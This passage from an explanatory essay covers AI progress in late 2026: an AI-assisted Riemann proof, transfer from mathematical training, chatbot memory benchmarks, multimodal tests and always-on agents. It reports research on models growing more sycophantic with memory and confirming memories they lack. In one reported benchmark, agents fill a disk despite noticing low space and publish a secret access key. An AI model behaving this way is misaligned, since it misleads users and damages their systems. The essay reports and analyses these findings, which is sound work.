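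The draft is unfinished. On page 522, Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was sound. If Masullo can repair the draft, people will have reached the same result without AI at about the same time, and the proof will look less like something only a machine could find. So far, only Alpöge's proof has passed a full check.

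The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. It has not decided whether Alpöge is eligible for the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, said "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, win general acceptance and have been published for at least two years. Even under those rules, the institute could not award the prize before late 2028.

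### The two Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The prize problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can produce infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't reach infinite speed, so such a solution would show where the equations stop describing them.

Globes reports that mathematicians still have less confidence in the proof OpenAI announced in September than in the Riemann proof, and that some critics accused the company of relying on earlier researchers' work more than it had acknowledged. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof.

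On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a 79-page paper claiming a stronger result, that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. This would prove more than the prize requires, because the rules would accept a breakdown caused partly by a smooth outside force. However, the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a record of calculations that others need to verify the proof, and this had not been released when the paper was published. According to reports in late November, nobody outside the team had checked the result. It should therefore count as a serious claim by good mathematicians, but it has much less support than the Riemann proof.

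### Superintelligence, faster research or a narrow skill

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had named it in advance. Bridson used the same comparison for mathematics as a whole. He told the BBC that people should no longer underestimate the raw intellectual ability of AI systems, and he expects scientific breakthroughs that seemed decades away to come much sooner.

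The best argument for this reading is that no one else had managed to prove the hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's chain of theta lifts may well be such a connection. Keating thought at first glance that the proof was quite unlike OpenAI's mixture of familiar ideas, and called it "several orders of magnitude more shocking". If a model can produce an original idea in number theory, it would be strange if it could never produce one in biology or economics.

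But the proof also depended on an expert to choose the direction and a checker that could reject every false step, and these conditions are rare elsewhere. A biologist who relies on a chain of 1,000 uncertain inferences has no such checker, and may need months of laboratory work to test just one of them. So a model can be very good at producing ideas and still get much less done in biology than in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, models might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

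People also disagree about what the proof means for AI research. Understanding AI suggests that work on the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, so the proof might be an early sign of faster progress. Some AI research is like this, such as rearranging a calculation so that it runs faster on a chip. But most AI research depends on experiments that have to wait for compute, whereas Lean can reject a bad lemma in seconds.

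Claude's mathematics improved rapidly in the same months that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, which is some evidence that the two are connected. But better models could explain both, and the proof doesn't show that mathematical ability sped up the research.

### Whether mathematical training carries over

Experiments can test part of this disagreement by training a model only on mathematics and measuring how its other abilities change. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning, testing them on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and simpler tasks such as following instructions. They divided each model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics, so a model that improved by 40% in mathematics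 and 10% elsewhere would have a ratio of 25%. Most models that had improved greatly at mathematics gained little elsewhere, and some got worse.

The models differed in too many ways to show why, so the researchers trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. One taught the model to imitate written solutions, and the other rewarded it when its own attempts reached correct answers. The model trained by imitation often lost ability in other areas, while the one trained with rewards kept its general skills and improved on many other tasks. Imitation also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than rewards did.

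How much mathematical training helps with another task also depends on that task. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models in six areas with checkable answers. The models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when they trained on a different area. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables unless they practised those tasks. Mathematical training seems mainly to help a model use what it has already learned, and to be less effective at teaching it what it lacks.

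Training on mathematics can also transfer bad habits. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics could cut the rate at which a model declined to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%. A model rewarded only for answers learns to always give one. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable and the correct response was to say so, the model largely went back to declining such questions. It also became more cautious about factual questions outside mathematics.

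Together these experiments are evidence against the strongest version of the checkability view, that training on mathematics improves only mathematics. But they don't support the idea that everything improves together. They used models far smaller than today's best, and nearly all of the other tasks had answer keys, whereas advice on a family quarrel has none, so a good result on science questions is only weak evidence that the model would give better advice.

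Results from the frontier models of late 2026 suggest the gap is still wide. In the month of the Riemann proof, models still failed to design useful evaluations for METR, and critics still complained about their prose. OpenAI's agents also failed at most tasks involving the code that runs finished models. Requests at work are often vague, whereas a mathematical problem usually contains everything needed to solve it.

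These comparisons are rough, because different people tested different models with very different budgets. A fairer test would give the model behind the Riemann proof an open-ended problem, such as designing a clinical trial, with the same amount of compute and a comparable expert to work with. Other experts would judge the result without knowing how much of it came from AI. If the model did about as well as it had in number theory, Yudkowsky's reading would be much harder to dismiss.

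### What it means for encryption

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives no way to break RSA, a widely used encryption method. News reports often mention that prime numbers protect data on the internet, which can give the impression that the proof endangers it. RSA is safe only as long as nobody can quickly recover two very large primes from their product, but the hypothesis concerns how primes are spread out. Attackers could also have tried any fast attack that relied on the hypothesis before it was proved, since almost everyone already believed it.

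AI mathematics in general could still matter, because nobody has proved that breaking RSA is hard. People believe it is hard mainly because good mathematicians have tried for decades and failed. Mathematicians also tried for decades to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed before it was proved in November, so failed attempts by people are now somewhat weaker evidence that a problem is out of reach. However, proving a true conjecture doesn't suggest that a fast way to break RSA exists.

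In late 2026, officials and technology companies were urging faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, if one can be built. This concern long predates the recent AI proofs. The American standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and its draft timetable from that November would end the use of RSA by 2035. Organisations have reason to switch earlier because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable computer exists. The case for switching therefore doesn't depend on AI mathematics, and calls to hurry aren't evidence that an AI system has broken any encryption.

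Better mathematics could also break post-quantum methods. These rely on other problems that people believe are hard, many of them about grids of points called lattices. In 2022 two researchers used a 1997 theorem about elliptic curves to break SIKE, a candidate for standardisation, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. An AI system that can draw on the literature might find more such connections. Defenders can use the same systems to look for weaknesses before a method is widely used. Many companies already combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

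## What gains in personalisation show

The quality of a holiday plan, unlike the correctness of a proof, depends on who asked for it. Since 2024 chatbots have become much better at remembering what users tell them, but there is far less evidence that they learn from a user as a new colleague would. If models are improving at everything, they should be improving at both remembering and learning. On the checkability view, learning from a user should lag.

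### Ways to fit a chatbot to one person

The simplest way to personalise a chatbot is with an instruction that the user writes once and the software adds to every conversation. OpenAI began testing these custom instructions in 2023. In an example from Engadget's *ChatGPT can now remember all your past conversations*, a user mentions having a family of four, and ChatGPT allows for this when suggesting dinner recipes.

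With saved facts, the chatbot itself takes notes on what the user says. ChatGPT gained this feature in 2024, but OpenAI's *Dreaming* says it relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Claude now saves facts on its own during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

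Notes miss details that were never written down, so chatbots also search old conversations. The usual method turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. When a new request arrives, the software finds the old passages whose numbers are closest to the request's and adds those passages to the model's input.

A model of the user's preferences goes further, because it predicts what she would like in cases she has never mentioned. It can be a written profile, like the one ChatGPT now compiles from many conversations, or a separate model that predicts how she would rate an answer. These predictions can be wrong even when every stored fact is right. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists known failures of Google's Gemini, which might plan a tour of Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or suggest heavy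 metal concerts to someone who bought tickets to one only for his brother.

The deepest method changes the model's own numbers, called weights, for each user. A common technique, LoRA, does this without copying the whole model. One layer might contain a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA keeps this grid fixed and trains two thin grids, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to it. The thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A personal version of a model is therefore easy to store, but finding enough evidence about one person to train it is much harder.

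When the companies describe memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they mention instructions, notes, search and profiles, but not separate weights for each user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may train on people's chats and memories if their settings allow it, but that training is for models that everyone shares.

The main products have become quite similar. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Google apps (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users in March (Syracuse University, *Claude has a memory. Here’s how to use it*), and OpenAI introduced its present memory system in June. All three companies did this within six months, so the features probably don't depend on a breakthrough in any one company's models.

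### One request, from storage to answer

OpenAI's Singapore example shows that several steps must work for a chatbot to remember a user's plans correctly. Suppose a user mentions in May that she is going to Singapore in July. A background process reads the conversation and stores the fact. After the trip, it should change the note from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

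In August she asks for takeaway food that is still available tonight. Her message doesn't mention a place, so the software has to work out that her location matters and retrieve her home town rather than her last trip. The model then has to use the retrieved notes properly when it answers her. In OpenAI's example of a good answer, it suggests restaurants near her home in California. In the example of a bad one, it assumes she is still in Singapore, where it is after five in the morning, and lists places there that stay open all night.

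If storing, updating, retrieving and using a fact each work 95% of the time, all four steps succeed only 81% of the time. The remedy also depends on which step failed, since storing facts better doesn't help if the model doesn't use them. Venkatachary describes a user who tells Gemini that he doesn't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The user can't tell whether Gemini didn't store the correction, didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it and recommended a steakhouse anyway.

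### How well chatbots remember

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), one of the standard tests, contains 500 questions about invented users, with the answers hidden in long chat histories, usually of about 115,000 tokens. The users reveal facts in passing. For example, one mentions a car bought last month while asking for help with car insurance. Some questions require a chatbot to combine information from several conversations or notice that a fact has changed. For others, the correct response is that the user never gave the information.

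In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 97 of the questions, using histories about a tenth as long. It ran on GPT-4o and answered 58% correctly from memory. The same model scored 92% when it could read the whole history, so most of the errors came from the memory software.

Two years later, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reported 95.6% on LongMemEval for its own memory software. Other researchers get much lower scores, so remembering facts may not be nearly a solved problem. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 65.6%, slightly less than the 66.6% that the same model scored by reading the whole history. That study used different models from *Agent Zero Memory* and switched off extended reasoning. Because of such differences, scores from different papers are a poor guide to progress, even on the same benchmark.

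A higher score on LoCoMo, another popular test, would now reflect the marking more than the system's memory. The test's ten conversations are about 16,000 tokens each, according to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), so a current model can simply read the whole conversation. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an independent audit that found errors in 99 of the 1,540 answers in the key. A system that got every question right would therefore score only 93.6% if the marking followed the key strictly, and *Agent Zero Memory* reports that same score. But the marking isn't strict, because the audit also found that an AI judge accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

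Models do worse when they have to act on what they remember. A newer benchmark, MemoryArena, gives an agent a series of tasks, such as planning within someone's constraints, in which later steps depend on what it learned earlier. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo score only 40% to 60% on MemoryArena.

OpenAI has used its own questions to test three generations of ChatGPT's memory. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

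| What ChatGPT has to do | 2024 system | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow the user's preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |

The gains in percentage points are shrinking as the scores approach 100%, but each new system has removed a similar share of the remaining failures. The 2025 system removed 45% of the failures to recall facts, and the 2026 system removed 46% of those that remained. For preferences, the reductions were 35% and 36%. The gaps between releases were 12 and 14 months, so progress was fast but shows no sign of accelerating. Three results on a company's private test are weak evidence, though, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the memory software from that of newer models.

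### Preferences that the user doesn't repeat

A chatbot can remember a preference and still ignore it. PrefEval tests this by having a user state a preference and later ask for something it affects, without repeating the preference. Such questions are useful only if the chatbot needs its memory to answer them. Otherwise, as *DolphinBench* (2026) points out, every system gets them right whether or not its memory works.

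*Leto* (2026) counts only the questions that a model got right with a memory system and wrong without one. With GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, its own system scored 59.3% on PrefEval, and no other approach exceeded 43%. The model was the same throughout, so the difference in scores shows that memory software alone makes a large difference to how well a chatbot follows preferences. The scores don't measure what the best chatbots can do today.

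*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark in which users' preferences change over time. It follows 20 invented people and asks the chatbot roughly 6,000 questions at different points in their histories. A newer benchmark, *DynamicMem* (2026), uses over two million tokens of activity for each user and tests the chatbot at five quarterly checkpoints. If a user has changed her exercise routine, the old one no longer counts as a correct answer.

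Invented users are probably more consistent than real ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) therefore starts from over a million actions by 200 real social-media users, such as engaging with posts. Its software infers the users' preferences from these actions, so the answer key consists of well-supported guesses. Some of these could be wrong, since a person may read a lot about a politician she dislikes.

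### Remembering a user and learning from one

Suppose a user edits three messages that a chatbot has drafted for her, deleting the apologies and exclamation marks each time. A chatbot that remembers this can leave them out of the next draft. If it had learned from her, it might also predict that she would want a plain condolence letter to a colleague, though she has never asked for one. *Beyond Recall* (2026) notes that every answer in LongMemEval is something somebody said in the conversation. The test doesn't measure whether a system can predict how the user would behave in a new situation, so a high score isn't evidence that the system could do this.

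Dwarkesh Patel thinks models' inability to keep learning on the job is the main reason AI hasn't replaced more office workers. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) calls continual learning a "huge bottleneck". A good employee is much more useful after six months than on the first day, while a model mostly starts each session as it started the last. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast. He thinks companies hold back because it is hard to get humanlike work out of these models, not because managers are stodgy.

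Patel's best argument is an analogy with learning the saxophone. A student normally improves by playing, listening and adjusting. In the analogy, a teacher instead sends each student away after one mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thinks correcting a model by rewriting its instructions is much the same.

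One reply is that office work is less like playing the saxophone than Patel suggests. Much of what an experienced employee knows can be written in a document, which every copy of a model can read in seconds. In his response to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done".

The best evidence on this comes from *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether records of past work can give an agent the knowledge of an experienced colleague. It uses up to 500 records of agents working on websites such as an online shop and an office service desk, and asks 451 questions about what someone who had worked on those sites would know. Without the records, the best frontier model answered only 14% correctly.

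The larger collection contains about 115 million tokens, or 230,000 per record, so a model with room for a million tokens could read only about four records at once. The usual search method scored 48.5%. The best method, which stored the records as files and had a coding agent search them, scored 72.5% but took about two minutes per question.

So written records can supply a lot of what Patel says models lack. But they worked much less well for "gotchas", the recurring problems that experienced staff learn to avoid. When the researchers gave a coding agent only the records that contained the answers, it correctly answered 99% of questions about things like page layouts, but only 52% of those about gotchas. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so a stronger model might do better. The questions also test knowledge of the work rather than the ability to do it.

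Notes will probably be enough for facts and procedures, but they are less likely to capture judgement that experts can't put into words, such as an editor's sense that a paragraph is in the wrong place. Patel predicted in December 2025 that a company would release something called continual learning in 2026, and that matching human learning might take another 5 to 10 years. OpenAI now says its memory system lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations", but the system updates ChatGPT's information about the user, not its skill at the work.

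### How much one user can teach a model

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model on one mathematics problem, and each attempt takes 100 seconds. In an hour the copies finish 36,000 attempts, and a program marks them all. Now suppose a user gets ten answers a day and rates or corrects one in 20, which gives 15 pieces of feedback a month. On these invented but fairly ordinary figures, the problem produces 2,400 times as much feedback in an hour as the user does in a month.

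The marked attempts are also easier to compare, because they all answer the same question, while the user's 15 reactions concern 15 different requests. But a written correction contains more information than a mark of right or wrong. If each of her corrections is worth 100 marked attempts, the ratio falls to 24. However, a developer can keep setting problems all month, which raises the ratio above 17,000.

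Pretraining has already taught a chatbot a great deal about how people differ, so feedback only has to show which sort of person this user is. In principle, 15 yes-or-no ratings could distinguish 2^15, or 32,768, types of user. Real ratings are less reliable, because people press the wrong button or are in a bad mood. If each rating has a 20% chance of being misleading, information theory limits it to about 28% of the information in a perfect one. Fifteen such ratings then carry at most as much information as about 4.2 perfect ones, enough to distinguish only about 18 types.

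Companies can also combine feedback from hundreds of millions of users, but that does little for a user whose taste is unusual.

### What personal information adds

Personal information can make a chatbot more persuasive, but the effect seems to be small. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated an issue online with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents knew basic details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, its odds of moving people towards its side were 81% higher than those of a human opponent who didn't have them. GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people when it lacked the details.

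The 81% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%, and the experiment was too small to show how much of the advantage came from personalisation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger study, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive, while personalisation made little difference. The most persuasive models worked mainly by offering a lot of information, although more of it was wrong.

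This is good evidence about political persuasion, where a strong argument probably works on many kinds of people, but it doesn't apply to every use of a chatbot. For example, a vegetarian and a steak lover need different restaurant recommendations, however well the chatbot writes.

Memory can also make a chatbot more flattering. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested models with real users' context and found that memory profiles tended to make them agree with the user more. Exceptions included GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, which may have been bad at building profiles. Models also echoed users' political views more when the context revealed those views.

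Researchers don't yet know exactly what causes this. The model might be adapting to the particular user, or any personal conversation might make it more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations by giving models profiles that either match the user or don't. If someone else's profile produced just as much flattery, the flattery would not be a response to the user's own views.

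*OP-Bench* (2026) includes a failure in which a chatbot confirms a memory it doesn't have. A user might ask about "that book you recommended", and the chatbot answers as if it remembers recommending one. Developers can train chatbots not to do this, since software can check what is in the memory. Flattery about someone's business plan is much harder to detect. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the feedback used to teach a chatbot their taste will also teach it to flatter them.

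### Privacy

Some of the most useful facts about a person are ones a chatbot shouldn't keep without permission. By default, Anthropic doesn't let Claude save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, though users can change this. Someone with a serious allergy may have to mention it in every conversation about food until she changes the setting. Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks.

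Privacy is a bigger obstacle to training a chatbot on information about its users than to storing that information as notes. A note about a user can stay in her account, and she can delete it. If a company trains a shared model on the same information, traces of it may affect answers to other people, and nobody has a reliable way to remove them. Training separate weights for each user would avoid this problem, because the company could delete them, but one person gives too little feedback to train them well.

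Company rules reflect this difference. Venkatachary says Google doesn't train Gemini directly on users' Gmail inboxes or photo libraries, though it does train on prompts, responses, and the summaries and excerpts that help produce answers. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. This seriously limits continual learning, because these workspaces contain much of the experience a model would need to do an accountant's or a nurse's job.

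### Better models or better software

Most of the recent gain in remembering facts seems to come from the software around the model. *Agent Zero Memory* tested its system with eight models and got scores between 92.2% and 95.6% on LongMemEval, while it lists an older memory system, Zep, at 71.2%. However, the models look so similar partly because their scores are close to the maximum. The strongest model still made 44% fewer errors than the weakest, with 4.4 per hundred questions compared with 7.8.

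Where scores are lower, the choice of model makes a more visible difference. *MemChain* (2026) scored 68.4% on LongMemEval with GPT-4.1 mini and 78.2% with the larger GPT-4.1. *Mem-Gallery* (2026), which tests conversations containing images, found that stronger models make better use of what the memory software retrieves. But well-organised memory beat badly organised memory with both weak and strong models, so a better model doesn't make up for poor organisation.

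Improvements in memory software can arrive quickly and spread to competitors within months, but once a chatbot can find nearly everything relevant that a user has said, better search adds little. These improvements also don't make the underlying model better at mathematics or research, so the jump in ChatGPT's recall since 2024 is weak evidence about the general pace of AI. Better use of the same stored notes would be stronger evidence, because it depends on the model's judgement about what a person wants. Researchers can measure this by keeping the memory system fixed and changing only the model, but so far they have mostly done so with small or older models.

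Continual learning could matter much more for the general pace of improvement. If copies of a model worked in thousands of offices and pooled what they learned, the model would improve at many jobs at once without developers having to build a reward for each. Patel expects this ability to arrive in stages, as learning from examples in a prompt did after GPT-3, so he doesn't expect runaway gains for the first company to make it work. He thinks competitors will have time to catch up.

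## How well models combine several streams of data

Much of what people want help with doesn't reach them as text. A user may want to know why the washing machine in her video is rattling, for example. Researchers call a model multimodal if it can handle several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Progress in multimodal models is a useful check on the general trend, because the best-known measures of AI progress rely mostly on text and code.

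### One sequence or separate tools

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. A multimodal model puts images and sound into the same sequence. The software cuts an image into small squares, and a neural network called an encoder turns each square into a list of numbers like the one for a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 lists. The software processes sound in a similar way, in short slices. For video, it usually takes about one frame per second and arranges the frames and sound in time order. The model can then connect a word in the user's question directly with part of a picture or a moment of speech.

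The alternative is to use a separate tool for each kind of data. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes older voice systems that turned speech into text, gave the text to a language model and turned its reply back into speech. Each step added delay, and the transcript lost the speaker's tone and pacing. If a user learns that her flight is cancelled and mutters "great", the model receives the word without the tone that shows she is annoyed.

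Transcripts are much cheaper, though. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini developers gave a rate of 32 tokens per second for sound, which comes to 115,200 tokens an hour. Each video frame took another 258 tokens at normal resolution or 66 at low resolution. At one frame per second,

(258 + 32) × 60 = 17,400 tokens per minute

so a context window (the most a model can take in at once) of one million tokens holds about 57 minutes of video. At low resolution it holds 170 minutes. At ten frames per second and normal resolution, it fills up in a little over six minutes. One frame per second is enough for most lectures, but a whole table-tennis shot can fall between two frames.

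Describing a picture or transcribing speech takes only one kind of data. Combining images and sound is harder, for example when a model has to match a remark to what was on the screen at the time. A model acting on a live stream must also decide when to act, without knowing what will come next.

### Right answers without the right evidence

Models can pass many tests of combining sound and pictures without combining the two. In *OmniReasoning*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus four such tests with the sound off, and it still answered 45% to 69% of the questions correctly. A higher score on these tests could therefore come from better vision alone.

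Their own benchmark has 1,150 questions that should need both sound and visuals. In one, a model has to work out a mother's birth year from an age that someone says aloud and a date on a calendar, then compare it with the year engraved inside a ring. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 22.5% with the sound off. The best model with sound, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 57.6%. The score might be lower on a random sample of such questions, because the researchers kept only those that an AI model could answer with both but not with only one. This removed some shortcuts, but probably also some of the hardest questions.

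Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, also asked models when the evidence for each answer appears. People wrote the benchmark's 1,027 questions about 392 videos and marked the relevant passages of sound and picture. The strictest score is

score = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × the smaller of the sound overlap and the picture overlap

The overlap is the time that the model's passages and the marked ones share, divided by the total time that either covers. If the marked passage runs from second 10 to second 14 and the model's runs from second 11 to second 16, they share three seconds out of six, so the overlap is 50%.

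Gemini 3.7 Flash again did best among 24 models, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. It answered 79.4% of the questions correctly but got only 35.1% on the strict score, while human experts got 94.3%. On the most complex questions, it answered 79.1% correctly, but its strict score was 12.3%. Dividing that strict score by the share of correct answers shows that the weaker overlap averaged only about 16% when the model answered these questions correctly.

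When the model answered correctly, it had usually pointed to roughly the right places. It got 70.8% on a looser score that counts any overlap with a marked passage, so the stricter score doesn't mean that it was mostly guessing. It may have used the evidence but reported the times badly, or named passages so long that they were bound to include it. The human score also seems surprisingly high, because two people who mark the same ten-second passage overlap by only 82% if one is a second late at both ends.

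Better training can help. Lin and colleagues generated about 130,000 training examples and used a method that gives more credit to reasoning that depends on both kinds of data. For each word in a model's answer, they measure how much more likely the word becomes when the model also gets written clues about the sound, the picture or both:

interaction = gain from both − gain from sound clues − gain from picture clues

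Suppose the sound clues raise the logarithm of a word's probability by 0.2, the picture clues by 0.3 and both together by 1.1. The extra 0.6 is the interaction, and it suggests that the word depends on the combination. Identifying such words partly addresses Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning rewards everything in a correct attempt equally. The new examples and method together raised an open model's score from 33.2% to 42.5% on the researchers' own benchmark and from 37.2% to 50.0% on the outside benchmark OmniVideoBench. So part of the weakness was probably a lack of suitable training, which developers can provide.

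Long recordings are a separate difficulty. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a secret word inserted into a single frame of a video more than ten hours long. But a frame like that stands out, and the question told the model what to look for. Connecting two ordinary moments an hour apart is harder, and there is much less evidence on how well models do it. EvaOmni's videos last at most 12 minutes, which would fill about a fifth of a million-token window at Google's token rate for video. *OmniSeek* (2026) notes that earlier tests focused on clips under five minutes, a gap that a newer benchmark, LVOmniBench, is meant to fill.

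### Using a computer while things change

Operating a computer requires an agent to read the screen, act and notice what has changed. In June 2026 a group led by XLANG Lab published *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 office and everyday tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the first OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the company's guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering an employee number from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.

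The table gives the best result for each of the three strongest models.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. An agent that reached 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% but complete none of them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests another agent on the same tasks, defines the two measures in the same way. Full completion requires a perfect final score, and the partial score is an average over all the tasks.

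A later score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit, so it should be compared with the June partial-credit score of 54.8%, not with the 20.6% of tasks fully completed. The rise from 54.8% to 72.6% gained about 39% of the missing credit. That is good progress, but far less than the more than threefold increase in finished tasks that a comparison with 20.6% would suggest. Partial scores can't be converted into completion rates, since GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Results also depend on the software around the model. For example, LongHorizon-Harness gives its agent direct access to the command line as well as the mouse and keyboard.

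The agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work, but rarely because they clicked on the wrong thing. They spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing mistakes. No model in the analysis by task length finished any task that took people more than 163 minutes.

OSWorld 2.0 is less informative about live streams than its design suggests. Only ten of its tasks change while the agent works, and six involve a display that keeps moving. The agents also see still screenshots, with a three-second pause after each action, so the test measures how they deal with a changing situation much more than whether they can follow video. GPT-5.5 used the screen only when it had no alternative and spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to other software, so a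 higher score could come from better programming.

### Assistants that are always on

Companies now sell assistants that watch a user's accounts and act without being asked. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) described an early version that prepared daily updates from the user's chats, feedback and calendar. A year later OpenAI launched Dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

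These connections, often called connectors, mostly supply the model with text. The user signs in to her email account and gives the assistant permission to use it. The model can then request, for example, all messages since nine o'clock, and the mail service returns them as text, which the software adds to the model's input. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* says Dots can use email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud. Frontier models can easily understand an email, so the hard part is noticing which emails matter.

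When a Dot looks on its own for useful things to do, its connections are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything in the user's apps. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports an example from OpenAI in which a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved. Users can also write their own rules about which actions need approval.

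In December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests that a Dot could notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once she approves. The company has given no figures for how often Dots succeed at such jobs or how often they interrupt people needlessly.

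False alarms could be a serious problem even for a very accurate assistant. If a user gets 200 messages a day and one message a week needs urgent action, an assistant that wrongly flags 1% of the others would interrupt her about 14 times a week. If it catches 95% of the urgent messages, only about one alert in 16 would be for one of them. She may start ignoring the alerts, or the developer may make the assistant flag fewer messages, so that it misses more urgent ones.

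Approval rules reduce the risk of a harmful action, but a user may not know enough to judge what she is approving. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent noticed that a computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task, which filled the disk. Another published a project with a secret access key in it. Those agents ran on earlier models than GPT-6 Astra, so Dots may well do better, but no comparable results for Dots are public.

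Users also have limited control over what a Dot remembers. They can ask it not to use something, but to clear what it has retained they have to delete the whole Dot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Several rivals sell similar products, including Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026).

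### Talking in real time

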